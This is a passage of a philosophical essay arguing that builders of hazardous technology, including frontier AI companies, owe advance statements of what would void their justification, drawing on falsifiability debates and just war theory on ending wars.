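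Carlsmith wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, appeal to the possibility that someone else will do it anyway. He added that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. A reader, Michael Dickens, soon asked below a copy of the post what conditions would make dropping out a good idea. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* puts the same question to companies and adds two more: how anyone will know when the conditions are met, and whether the company will follow through. A builder could sincerely answer the first question and have no answer to the other two.

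An answer is weaker evidence of sincerity when it is easier to fake. Suppose outsiders think a builder is equally likely to be sincere or to have another motive. Suppose also that, when asked without warning, 80% of sincere builders and 40% of the others can name a condition that would void their justification. A builder who names one is then about 67% likely to be sincere, and a builder who can't is 25% likely. Once builders expect the question, most will prepare an answer. If 95% of sincere builders and 90% of the others can then name a condition, doing so raises the estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

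An Anthropic researcher made much the same objection to lovkush at a house party, predicting that with public red lines, people would just copy a meaningless standard statement. Lovkush suggested that researchers instead post every six months that they had reflected on the work and decided to stay or leave, and later suggested a private conversation at the same interval. Either practice would help with the duty to review, which may be more useful to a junior researcher, but would not commit anyone to saying in advance what would void their justification.

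A person can also be sincere without being able to say in advance what would change their mind. Many people would know what ended a friendship when it happened but couldn't have listed it beforehand. And those who can say what would change their mind may still fail to act on it later. When Feynman joined the bomb work, he could have said exactly and honestly why, but he still didn't reconsider when Germany fell.

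Even proof of a bad motive wouldn't show that the work was wrong. In Scanlon's view, if a dying patient wants a painkiller that will also kill her, a doctor may give it to her even if the doctor hopes to inherit her money. Similarly, a greedy company might be justified in building the technology if the threat is real. Just war theorists who require a right intention would dispute this. But Scanlon accepts that intentions help to predict what people will do. A builder who wants the technology for its own sake is less likely to stop when the threat ends, so outsiders have a reason to ask about motives before they let the work begin.

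### When a condition becomes a licence

Once a builder lists the conditions that would void its justification, it may treat the list as permission to continue until one of them is met exactly. If an employee argues that repeated accidents have made the work too dangerous, managers may reply that accidents aren't on the list. The duty to stop doesn't depend on the list, and a careful builder would state that other facts could also void the justification, but that may not help the employee much in the argument. The risk is greatest when the builder lists only one condition and thinks it is unlikely to occur.

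It also matters whether the statement is a promise. Carlsmith noted that some of Anthropic's public statements suggested reluctance to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that this impression plausibly helped its standing with safety-minded people and investors. He thinks benefiting from genuine reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. The two are different, but people who joined or invested because of the reluctance may not have known whether Anthropic had made a promise or only expressed a reluctance that could give way.

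In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, said he resigned because the company had sold AI to the military without barring its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He saw this as a betrayal of a promise made at the company's founding. A builder that wants to keep the right to change its mind should say so while people are still deciding whether to rely on it.

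### Who owes it, and to whom

A junior scientist controls little except their own labour. They should know what would make them leave and be able to tell a colleague who asks, but a duty to publish seems too strong. Lovkush applies the duty especially to signers of "Pacing the Frontier". In that statement, employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A signer can consistently believe that governments may need to slow everyone down and that one resignation would achieve nothing, but they still owe an honest answer about what would change their mind.

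Saunders describes agreements under which departing OpenAI staff could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI later took steps to undo these agreements. A company that restricts what its scientists may say has more reason to make a statement itself.

A project leader owes more than a junior scientist does, first of all to the people they recruit. Feynman started work within hours of hearing from Bob Wilson about the German danger. A leader who recruits people by citing a rival's threat is appealing to their consciences as well as asking for their time, and should write down what would end the threat and show them that statement. The leader also owes them any news that bears on the threat, which makes Groves's reported attempt to limit the Alsos findings look worse than ordinary military secrecy.

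A company has no public mandate for the risk it imposes. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to put every living human at risk of extinction, though he went to work for such a company. A company in that position owes the public a published statement. Telling its board and investors is not enough, because they profit if the work continues.

A state can claim authority from its citizens, and in most of its work it already accepts something like the strong version. Ponomarenko and Friedman observe in *Democratic Accountability and Policing* that American government agencies typically have transparent rules in place before officials act. Weapons programmes are an obvious exception. Congress knew little about the Manhattan Project, and Saunders argues that fear of leaks should excuse such secrecy only if there is a specific threat based on active intelligence. A state that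 can't safely publish what would void its justification can still tell a legislative committee. The committee doesn't represent foreigners whom the research endangers, so the state owes them at least a public outline, unless that would reveal too much to a rival.

### Size, irreversibility and secrecy

A larger hazard strengthens the duty, though not on every theory. Scanlon considers how badly each person could fare and doesn't add up many people's complaints against a principle. On his view, a laboratory that endangers a village owes each villager as much as it would owe each resident of a continent exposed to the same danger. The worry about self-judgement, however, grows with the project, because more money and more careers usually depend on a bigger one.

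If the harm can't be undone, the builder can't discover its standard by trial and error. Saunders says that when failures are unrecoverable, he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. Someone facing an aggressive rival could answer that the rival's victory might be unrecoverable too. Even so, the builder should decide what would void its justification before the irreversible step, which may come well after the research begins. A team could reasonably start with a rough list, but it would owe a precise one before testing a weapon or releasing an organism.

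Secrecy makes a statement more necessary but riskier to publish. Neighbours can notice if a chemical plant keeps running after its purpose has gone, but they can't watch a laboratory whose existence is classified. The builder's own statement may then be the only thing anyone could check its conduct against. If publishing the statement would be dangerous, the builder should deposit it with someone who has both clearance and the power to stop the work. Chadwick could pass on the news from Strasbourg to Rotblat and help him leave the project, but had no power to stop it.

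## The comparison with falsifiability in science

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether people who propose a theory must say beforehand what would count against it. Requiring people who justify hazardous work to state in advance what would void their justification is much the same, so the philosophers' arguments for and against are worth applying here.

### Theories that fit every result

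Popper (1962) recalls in *Conjectures and Refutations* that in 1919, as a student in Vienna, he grew dissatisfied with Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's individual psychology. He did social work with Adler, and once described to him a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. He said he was sure because of his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

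Popper later compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save a child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. The theories' admirers saw this as a strength, but he decided it was a weakness, because observers learn nothing from finding that a theory fits if they would have found a fit whatever happened.

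Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it, which astronomers could check by photographing them during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition had just found the shift. If the photographs had clearly shown no shift, as everyone before Einstein would have expected, they would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction like this one, and that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it.

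In a footnote about psychoanalysts' clinical observations, Popper wrote that a theory gains real support only from attempts to refute it, and that for these "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He said people must agree which observations would mean that the theory had failed, and he doubted that analysts had ever discussed such criteria.

An official can believe in a rival's threat the way Adler believed in inferiority, counting whatever happens as confirmation. If the rival's physicists publish, he concludes that they are dangerously competent, and if they stop publishing, he concludes that the army must have recruited them. He takes an offer of talks as a way of playing for time, and a refusal as a sign that the rival has something to hide. He will collect many confirmations without learning anything about the threat.

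The official could still be right about the threat. Popper asked which theories were scientific, and he kept that question separate from which were true or acceptable. He thought Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that an untestable idea might become testable later. But the official can't offer his full files as evidence until he can say what report would have counted against him.

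### What would have to happen?

The British philosopher Antony Flew made the same demand of religious believers in a short paper in 1950. Flew later said the paper had some claim to be the most widely read philosophical publication of the next half-century. *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) reprints it with two replies.

Flew tells of two explorers who find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener appears. The believer says that the gardener is invisible, then that he is also intangible and has no scent. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called this way of qualifying a claim "death by a thousand qualifications". He reasoned that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so someone who lets nothing count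 against a claim hasn't asserted anything. He asked the other contributors what would have to happen to disprove, for them, the love or the existence of God.

R. M. Hare conceded that Flew's argument succeeded on its own terms, and replied with a story about a lunatic who is convinced that all dons, the teachers at Oxford, want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the mildest dons they can find, but after each friendly meeting he attributes the don's manner to "diabolical cunning". The lunatic asserts nothing by Flew's test, yet he differs from his friends in a way that matters. Hare called such a basic outlook a *blik*, and thought that sane people have them too. Most drivers, for example, trust the steel in their steering. Someone with the opposite blik would never get into a car, and no number of safe journeys would change his mind.

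A builder's conviction that a certain government will always seek domination may be a blik. The builder can interpret inspections, concessions and even a change of leader as cunning. Hare's story shows that this conviction isn't empty, since it changes what the builder does. But Basil Mitchell, the third contributor, points out that nobody can have reasons for a blik. If so, a builder who relies on one is asking other people to accept a grave risk because of an outlook it can't give reasons for, and they could reasonably refuse.

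Mitchell's own story is harder to answer. In an occupied country, a partisan meets a Stranger who claims to command the resistance and asks for his trust whatever happens. The partisan is deeply impressed and agrees. Later he sometimes sees the Stranger helping the resistance, and sometimes sees him in police uniform, handing patriots over to the enemy. The partisan's friends ask what the Stranger would have to do before he admitted he was wrong to trust him, and he refuses to answer. Mitchell thinks the partisan can be reasonable if he feels the full force of the evidence against the Stranger. But Mitchell does not think "one can say in advance" how long the partisan can hold out before his trust becomes silly.

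Many sensible judgements about the intentions of other people and governments are like this. Still, the partisan admits that handing over patriots counts against what he believes. A builder could at least do the same by naming what would weaken its case, even if it can't say at what point the case would fail. The partisan's trust also endangers his friends, because the Stranger could hand them over next, so they have a better claim to an answer than someone who is merely curious about his beliefs.

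### Lakatos's standard, and why he rejected it

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known wording of the standard in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), where he wrote that intellectual honesty consists in "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give one's position up". He was describing Popper's view, on which Marxists and Freudians are dishonest because they refuse to do this. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he added that a committed Marxist is bound to find it immoral to specify what would refute Marxism. Someone working on a national weapons project could similarly find it disloyal to discuss what would make the project unnecessary.

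Lakatos himself rejected the standard because good scientists don't meet it. He said that if Popper had asked Newtonians which experiment would make them abandon Newton, some would have been as baffled as the Marxists. When Newton published his theory, people already knew it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion. The physicist Kaufmann refuted Einstein's theory of relativity in the year it appeared. Scientists have "thick skins", and if they had dropped every theory that conflicted with an observation, they would have none left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that history of science in a sense falsified the simpler versions of Popper's view, since they make too many scientists look irrational.

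One of Lakatos's cases is Prout's theory that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The chemist Stas found that chlorine's was 35.5. This apparent refutation depended on the assumption that the chemists' purifying procedures left a single pure substance. They left a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and Lakatos counts the episode as a win for Prout. He concluded that no theory rules out a state of affairs that anyone can specify in advance. In his view, an observation can show only that several theories are inconsistent with one another, and scientists shouldn't discard one until they have something better.

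Imre Lakatos proposed to judge a whole research programme by its record. A programme is progressive if it leads people to new facts, as Newton's led Halley to predict the return of a comet seventy-two years ahead. It is degenerating if its defenders only explain events after they have happened, as Marxists did with the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956. Honesty requires scientists to keep the record public, but "it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to improve it.

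If Lakatos is right, the builder's duty to state needs some other ground than honesty.

### The empty search and the hidden programme

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained why refutations are easy to resist. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that the prediction came from a group of assumptions, including some about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. Foucault's result showed that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with the result if they had cared to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart to find the problem the way a watchmaker can with a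 watch.

The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, he wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, such as dismissing a contrary observation as a hallucination. He later regretted putting it so strongly. Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's position doesn't imply that one can always save any hypothesis. Philosophers nevertheless call the general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem.

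A builder faces this problem whenever a search for the rival's programme finds nothing. The claim that the rival has a programme implies that inspectors will find it only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the inspectors went to the right places and that such a programme needs a large plant. After an empty search, the builder can give up either its belief in the programme or one of these assumptions. It keeps the belief and concludes that the rival has hidden the programme, while others conclude that there isn't one.

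A rival may sometimes have hidden its programme, as Frisch and Peierls warned, so it would be foolish to forbid a builder to suspect concealment. But the timing of the suspicion matters. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a programme, and that a search would find a real one 80% of the time and never report one that didn't exist. If the search finds nothing, the builder should lower its estimate to about 17%, below the 20% threshold in the earlier worked example. But if the builder decides after the search that this rival hides things so well that inspectors would find a real programme only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 47%, and the work continues.

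The result would be different for a builder that had allowed, before anyone searched, a one-in-four chance that any programme would be that well hidden. One empty search would lower its estimate to 27%, and a second independent search would lower it to 19%. It would still reach the threshold, though later than a builder that had assumed less concealment.

In an advance statement, the builder should therefore commit to stopping if the rival has no programme, and specify how much weight it will give a search that finds no such programme. Lakatos is right that people have to decide which assumptions to trust during a test, and that observation alone can't settle this, but a builder can make that decision before it knows which answer will suit it.

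The builder may still have a good reason to change an assumption later. Lakatos notes that Newtonians who saw a planet stray from its path might propose an unknown planet to explain it, but they also calculated its position and mass so that astronomers could look for it. Someone who claims that a weapons plant is hidden can similarly work out how much electricity it would need and who would have to supply the ore. If investigators then find an unexplained load on the power grid, the claim gains some support. If they find nothing, and the builder replies that the rival must have hidden the power station too, the claim is starting to resemble the one about Flew's gardener, which was qualified until no observation could count against it.

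### Why the date should matter

A critic can object that evidence supports a claim equally well whether someone predicted it or only saw its relevance afterwards. Suppose one builder says in January that satellite photographs will show a new cooling tower by June if the threat is real, and that it will stop work if no tower appears. The tower appears. A second builder says nothing in January, sees the same tower in June and says that a weapons programme would need one. It isn't obvious that the first builder has better evidence of the threat.

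Philosophers have disagreed since at least the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicts it than when the theory accommodates it, meaning that someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts the dispute. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary, and said that theories proposed before the data usually just have other support. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus still find considerable disagreement.

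In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher defends the value of prediction by imagining two people who each say that the hundredth toss of a coin will be heads. One has watched the first 99 tosses and recites the results, while the other predicted all 99 correctly before the coin was tossed. Most people would trust the second person, because she is far more likely to have a reliable method than to have guessed 99 tosses by luck. The timing of her predictions is evidence about her method, though not about the coin.

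Most versions of what Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, calls weak predictivism hold that prediction is a sign of some other merit, but they differ over which. Peter Lipton proposed the absence of fudging, since a scientist who already has the data may force a theory to fit and may be a poor judge of whether she has done so. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, worry about theories that fit the random noise in the data as well as the pattern, and suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against this.

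Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found some high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. Intelligence agencies face the same problem. If an agency watches 40 unrelated signs of a weapons programme, and each has a 5% chance of looking alarming when there is no programme, the chance that at least one will look alarming is about 87%. If the agency had named in advance the three signs that mattered, the chance would be about 14%. Preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, is meant to address this problem.

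On this view, the first builder's tower is better evidence only because outsiders can't tell how the second builder would have explained a photograph without a tower. If disinterested people could watch all of a builder's reasoning, the date would add little. (Roger White disagrees, because even fully informed people can't be certain how reliable their methods are.) Builders rarely work under such scrutiny, so in practice the date usually matters.

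Dellsén points out that naming the evidence in advance gives scientists a motive to fabricate or manipulate data to match their prediction, whereas a scientist who is still looking for a hypothesis can simply choose one that fits the data. Scientists can also distort data without meaning to. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which he thought made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect too. N-rays don't exist, but Dellsén thinks that Blondlot and at least some of the others sincerely believed their reports.

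A builder that has promised to stop if there is no tower has a similar motive to find one in a blurred photograph. Before the promise, it could have reinterpreted the photograph without misreporting it. Misreporting is more clearly wrong than reinterpreting, and outsiders can prove it more easily if they can get the photograph. But the promise is worth much less if only the builder's own analysts see the photograph.

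### Where a justification differs from a theory

The comparison with science works best for the premise that the rival is likely to get the technology. A forecast that the rival will test a device within three years can be refuted as readily as Halley's prediction of a comet's return. The comparison is weaker for the premise that the rival's success would be far worse than its failure. That premise combines a prediction about what the rival would do with a value judgement about how bad it would be, and observations can't refute a value judgement.

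A justification is also a reason for acting, so it can lapse before anyone has refuted the claim behind it. If the justification requires at least a 20% chance that the claim is true, a builder should stop when its estimate falls to 15%, even though a claim with a 15% chance of being true has not been refuted. An advance statement therefore has to include a level of probability or its equivalent in evidence, which Popper's demand does not require.

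A hazardous project can continue after its original justification has been refuted if its builders have another reason for it. Defenders of a refuted theory, by contrast, have to adjust the theory or explain away the evidence. At Los Alamos, the belief in a German bomb was openly given up but the work went on, and by then some of the scientists had the war with Japan as a reason to continue. Popper's criteria would not have caught this, because nobody needed to defend the abandoned belief. A builder should therefore state its reason along with the defeaters, and should have to argue from the beginning for any different reason it later wants to rely on.

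Wrongly abandoning a weapon is also harder to undo than wrongly rejecting a theory. The Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory in 1616 and took it off the Index, its list of forbidden books, in 1820, and the delay did not make the theory less true. Chemists could also return to Prout's theory. But a government that abandons a weapon because of a false report may not get a second chance if the rival finishes first and uses its advantage. This is a serious reason not to stop at the first sign that the threat has faded.

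For a builder of hazardous technology, the fear of stopping by mistake is a better reason to set a high threshold for stopping than to refuse to name one, since the builder can choose how high the threshold is. The builder can also pause before dismantling anything, keeping its staff and designs so that it can start again.

### Is the builder's duty stricter than the scientist's?

Lakatos had good reasons for being lenient with stubborn scientists. A new research programme may take decades to produce anything, so science would lose a great deal if everyone gave up early. Scientists who abandon a theory before they have a better one also have nothing to calculate with. An astronomer who clings to a failing theory mostly harms his own career, because his colleagues can adopt a better one without waiting for him.

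These reasons mostly don't carry over to hazardous research. A builder can give up its project without having a better one to replace it, because not building is always an alternative. A builder that stubbornly continues also keeps exposing other people to accidents and theft. If nine laboratories stop making a dangerous organism and the tenth continues, people still face the danger from the tenth.

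But people outside the laboratory may also depend on the builder not stopping too soon. A government that drops a necessary defence may leave millions of people exposed, whereas an astronomer does little damage by dropping a good theory too early. So a stricter duty can't simply require builders to stop on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to change theories.

The duty is stricter than the demand for falsifiability in that a builder has less freedom than a scientist to leave its standard open. The stakes are higher on both sides, so it matters more where the standard lies, and a builder that sets it late is judging its own case. A scientist may reasonably say that she will know a refutation when she sees one, but a builder who says this is asking the people it endangers to trust its future judgement where it is least reliable.

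The stricter duty depends on danger to others, so it also applies to some scientists. Dellsén recalls Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent study linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which claimed that eight of 12 children had shown symptoms within three days of vaccination when only one had. Even an honest researcher with the same hypothesis would have owed parents a clear account of what would make him withdraw it, because children could catch measles while he waited for better data. Newtonians who couldn't say what would make them give up Newton's theory had no such duty, because their indecision didn't endanger anyone.

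## When a justified war must end, and whether the conditions must be announced

Like hazardous research, war does grave harm that only a special reason can justify, and that reason may cease to hold while the fighting continues. Writers on just war have mostly asked when a state may start a war and how it may fight. An essay in Boston Review on the war in Afghanistan lists six conditions for starting one, known as *jus ad bellum*. The state must have a just cause, typically defence against aggression, and the right intention, which means fighting for that cause rather than for gain. A legitimate authority must make the decision. War must be the morally best way to achieve the aim and have a reasonable chance of success, and its harm must be proportionate to the aim's value.

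The question of whether a war must stop once it has begun received little attention until 2008, when the philosophers Darrel Moellendorf and David Rodin independently published papers on it. Moellendorf calls the conditions for continuing or ending a war *jus ex bello*, and Rodin calls them *jus terminatio*.

### A just start is neither necessary nor sufficient

Moellendorf (2008), in *Jus ex Bello*, argues that a war may have to end before victory even if it met four of the conditions for starting one (just cause, likelihood of success, proportionality and last resort). He also argues that it may be right to continue a war that failed one or more of these conditions when it began.

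The first claim rests mostly on likelihood of success. A war that was likely to succeed can still go badly. The intelligence may also have been wrong through nobody's fault, and the mistake may become clear only during the fighting. Moellendorf concludes that anyone who thinks a war is just has to keep reassessing its chances of success.

For the second claim, Moellendorf goes through the conditions in turn. A war's chances of success can improve. A review of the essay collection *How to End a War* (2023), for example, judged that Ukraine's chances against Russia had improved since the war began. A state that attacked without trying diplomacy can't now try it first, and the war may have ended any prospect of talks. If everything else favours fighting on, he doesn't think the earlier failure is enough to require the state to stop.

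A war can also acquire a just cause after it has begun. Moellendorf supposes for the sake of argument that neither Iraq's possible weapons nor the hope of a democratic government justified the 2003 invasion. Several years later, an American withdrawal might have caused the Iraqi state to collapse, with ethnic cleansing or a regional war, and preventing that could be a just cause. He doesn't argue that it was a sufficient reason to stay.

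Both claims carry over to hazardous research. Researchers who were right to start a project may have to stop before they finish it. And even if a laboratory should never have opened, closing it immediately may be wrong, because its team may be the only one able to contain an organism it made.

### Four conditions for continuing

Moellendorf adapts the conditions for starting a war into four conditions for continuing one, and each suggests a question for a builder.

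| Condition for continuing a war | Question for a builder |
|---|---|
| Just cause: the war remedies an injustice that still exists, one that arose during the war, or one that would probably follow a withdrawal. | Would the rival's success still be a grave harm, or would stopping now cause one? |
| Proportionality: the remedy is worth its moral price. | Does the harm that the work will prevent still exceed the harm it does? |
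| Likelihood of success: the war will probably achieve the remedy. | Can the builder still finish in time, and would that protect anyone? |
| Pursuit of diplomatic remedies: no diplomatic remedy is available, and the belligerent has tried to create one. | Since it began, has the builder tried to arrange a treaty, inspections or a joint pause? |

The questions largely overlap with the five premises of a rival-threat justification, but the last one is more demanding. Moellendorf says that a belligerent must not only watch for openings but also take the initiative when the circumstances seem right. He criticises President George W. Bush for rejecting, without trying it, the Iraq Study Group's advice to involve other countries in the region. By the same standard, a builder can't say that no treaty is available if it has never proposed one.

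The first condition allows forecasts of what would happen after a withdrawal, which Moellendorf warns make any claim of just cause less certain. In a poll of Iraqis in the summer of 2007, 47% wanted American forces to leave immediately, and 65 to 70% thought the recent increase in troops had worsened security. He takes this as a sign that the American presence might itself have been destabilising. Builders make a similar forecast when they say that only reckless people would remain if they left the field. They should at least find out whether the people they claim to be protecting agree.

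Critics can attack such a forecast in two incompatible ways. Some say the calamity wouldn't happen if the army left, so there is no just cause. Others say it will happen whether the army leaves or not, so there is no chance of success. Moellendorf hopes no critic says both. But a builder can't dismiss its critics just because they contradict one another, since its justification fails if either group is right. An advance statement should therefore name what would prove each group right.

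Moral rules also apply to how a belligerent ends a war. A withdrawing army must limit casualties and avoid damaging vital infrastructure or the institutions that keep order. If the war had a just cause but failed another condition, the belligerent must also mitigate the injustice that it can't remedy. Moellendorf asks whether the United States could have left Iraq partitioned, or shielded the relatively stable Kurdish region from a civil war elsewhere in the country.

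Suppose a laboratory makes a dangerous virus to design a vaccine, then learns that the vaccine can't be ready before a rival's attack. It should stop the research, but the people it meant to protect are still in danger. It should give public health agencies whatever it has learned and secure or destroy its stocks of the virus. The laboratory could plan for this in its advance statement, because without a plan for stopping safely, it can later use the danger of stopping as a reason to continue.

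### Harm already done

In *Ending War*, Rodin (2011) imagines a war whose aims justify up to 1,000 deaths. After 500 deaths and almost no progress, winning is now expected to take another 700. The first 500 deaths can't be undone, and 700 is fewer than the 1,000 that the aims could justify, so it seems odd to forbid the state to continue. But the war would then cause 1,200 deaths in total, more than its aims can justify.

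Rodin thinks that ignoring the first 500 deaths would give a failing army almost limitless permission to escalate, especially because professional soldiers tend to believe that one more push will succeed. He suggests demanding much stronger evidence for the new estimate, because the old one was wrong. He also suggests that it can sometimes be right to continue a war that is unjust as a whole, because if it stopped, the 500 deaths would have achieved nothing. He calls this a sunk costs dilemma in *The war trap* (2015).

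The philosopher Cécile Fabre (2014), in *War Exit*, disagrees. In her example, the limit is 15,000 deaths, 10,000 people have died for negligible gains, and victory would require 8,000 more deaths. She argues that the limit hardly restrains leaders if they may disregard past deaths each time they recalculate. At the start of the war, the limit also protected the 3,000 people whose deaths would exceed it, and they would lose that protection only because the campaign had gone badly.

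In *Ending Wars* (2015), a later survey of the debate, Moellendorf sides with Fabre. He discusses an example from Jeff McMahan, who thinks that only future deaths count. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it, and it is permissible to kill up to three people to save them. The first attempt fails and causes an explosion that kills three people. A second attempt would save the five but kill one more person. McMahan would weigh only that one further death against the five lives. Moellendorf replies that if the switch kept failing, the bystander could then go on killing people without limit.

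The test of whether building prevents more harm than it causes has the same ambiguity. Suppose that accidents have already done 15 units of harm, and that the remaining work would do 8 more and prevent 20. If only future harm counts, the builder should continue. If past harm counts too, the whole project would cause 23 units of harm to prevent 20.

A builder should therefore state both a ceiling on the total harm it will accept and a threshold for the rival's chance of success. Even if Fabre and Moellendorf are wrong that the ceiling is absolute, and Rodin is right that a builder may sometimes exceed it, the builder needs a ceiling to know when it must produce the stronger evidence.

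Even below the ceiling, an army may not kill more people than its aims require. Moellendorf imagines a war that is half over and has caused only 20% of the killings that its aims would justify. If the second half will be no harder, the army may not kill four times as many people in it just because the total would stay within the limit.

Leaders sometimes treat past losses as a reason to continue a war. In 2015 Senator John McCain opposed withdrawing troops from Afghanistan partly so that American sacrifices "will not have been in vain", as Boston Review reports. Fabre argues that redeeming the dead either is a just cause by itself or adds nothing to the original one. If it is a just cause by itself, soldiers could kill people for the sake of the dead, whom nobody can now protect. The same reasoning applies to a builder that has lost ten years and several technicians to a project. Those losses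 can't justify finishing it if the remaining reasons aren't good enough.

### What a bad start leaves behind

Fabre wants to separate the ethics of leaving a war from the ethics of entering it, but she doubts that leaving needs its own principles and instead applies the usual conditions again at a later date. According to Moellendorf, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly sees only one question, whether fighting is justified, and thinks people must ask it constantly. Moellendorf replies that whether to start a war and whether to continue it are different questions, because the answers can differ. This dispute matters little for a builder, since on any of these views it has to keep checking whether its work is still justified.

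The disagreement with Rodin matters more in practice. Rodin holds that a war begun unjustly remains wrong even when the belligerent has a duty to continue it. He imagines a man who has been wrongfully dangling someone out of a window, realizes that this is wrong, and isn't strong enough to pull the victim back in. The man must not let go, but Rodin thinks he still wrongs the victim by dangling him. Moellendorf answers that the man is now rescuing his victim, and that a passer-by who took over and held on would do nothing wrong.

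In another of Rodin's examples, a squatter accidentally starts a fire in the house he is occupying. He has to stay and put it out, and may have a stronger duty to do so than a lawful guest who didn't cause it, but this gives him no right to the house. Similarly, a company that recklessly made a dangerous organism may have to keep its laboratory open to contain it, but that wouldn't justify making a second one. Moellendorf could agree, because the man at the window counts as a rescuer only if he is really trying to get his victim inside.

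Daniel Statman (2015), in *Ending war short of victory?*, finds it hard to explain why a just war should stop early. War causes so much suffering that perhaps only a clear and lasting victory could justify it, and that reasoning leads towards annihilating the enemy. Statman thinks the best reason for stopping short of this rests on a social contract. He then considers wars in which no effective contract exists.

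Fabre reaches the same result without a contract. In her view, a state may have to stop because continuing would kill people who have a right not to be killed, and it may owe this duty to enemy soldiers, civilians or its own forces. Her account suits hazardous research better. Most of the people a laboratory endangers aren't parties to its contest with a rival, so the laboratory's duty to them can't depend on whether the rival accepts any rules.

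### When a new reason appears

If a war can acquire a new just cause, so can a hazardous project, which makes it difficult to state in advance what should end the project. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had written in 1943 that they would stop if Germany gave up its bomb project. By December 1944 they had good evidence that Germany had done so, but the war with Japan offered another reason to continue. Builders who follow an outdated statement may stop when they ought to continue, but if they can set the statement aside whenever circumstances change, it hardly commits them to anything.

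One reply is that when a defeater is met, it voids only the old justification. The builder may no longer rely on that justification and has to argue openly for any new one. Moellendorf's 2015 chapter supports this reply by arguing that when the cause of a war changes, all the other conditions must be reassessed, because they concern whether the war is likely to achieve that particular cause, whether it is necessary for it, and whether its harms are proportionate to it. He adds that a war with a new cause is arguably a new war. Rotblat's case for building the bomb, for example, was that it would deter Hitler from using one. That argument doesn't address whether the Allies could justly drop it on cities in a country that had no bomb.

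A builder could still argue for a new reason as a formality, having already decided to accept it. Fabre has a useful test for this. An invaded country may find that it can recover only 90% of its lost territory. She thinks it may fight on if it would have had a just cause for war had the enemy tried to take only that 90%. If the remaining gains are too small to have justified starting a war, it has a duty to stop unless some other cause has arisen. For a builder, the test is whether the new aim is serious enough to have justified starting the project.

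That would rule out several common reasons for finishing, including curiosity, careers and prestige. Fabre thinks losing prestige can justify more killing only if the loss would undermine people's prospects of a minimally decent life, and even then only under strict conditions. Rodin gives some weight to the harms of defeat, since avoiding them becomes another aim once a just war has begun. But he concludes that a state should include them in its estimate before it starts fighting. A company that expects to be ruined if it ever stops its research should likewise take that into account before it begins.

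The new reason may also be the builder's own fault, as when a rival starts a programme because it has heard about the builder's. Fabre considers wars that gain a just cause through the belligerent's own wrongdoing, and asks who would benefit if the fighting continued. If continuing would protect people who share responsibility for the original wrong but harm innocent people, the belligerent should leave. If continuing would protect innocent people who never supported the war, the belligerent may stay. She admits that this could encourage others to start unjust wars in the hope of a later excuse, but notes Rodin's view that leaders should remain liable to punishment for starting one. So a builder that provoked a rival may sometimes be right to continue in order to protect bystanders, but it can't cite the rival's programme as proof that it was right to begin.

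Fabre is sympathetic to the idea that a wholly new cause begins a new war, so that the count of deaths starts again from zero. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could clear a bad safety record by announcing a new purpose. Even if past accidents no longer count morally against the laboratory, they are still evidence of how dangerous the work is, and anyone making the new argument has to use them to estimate future harm.

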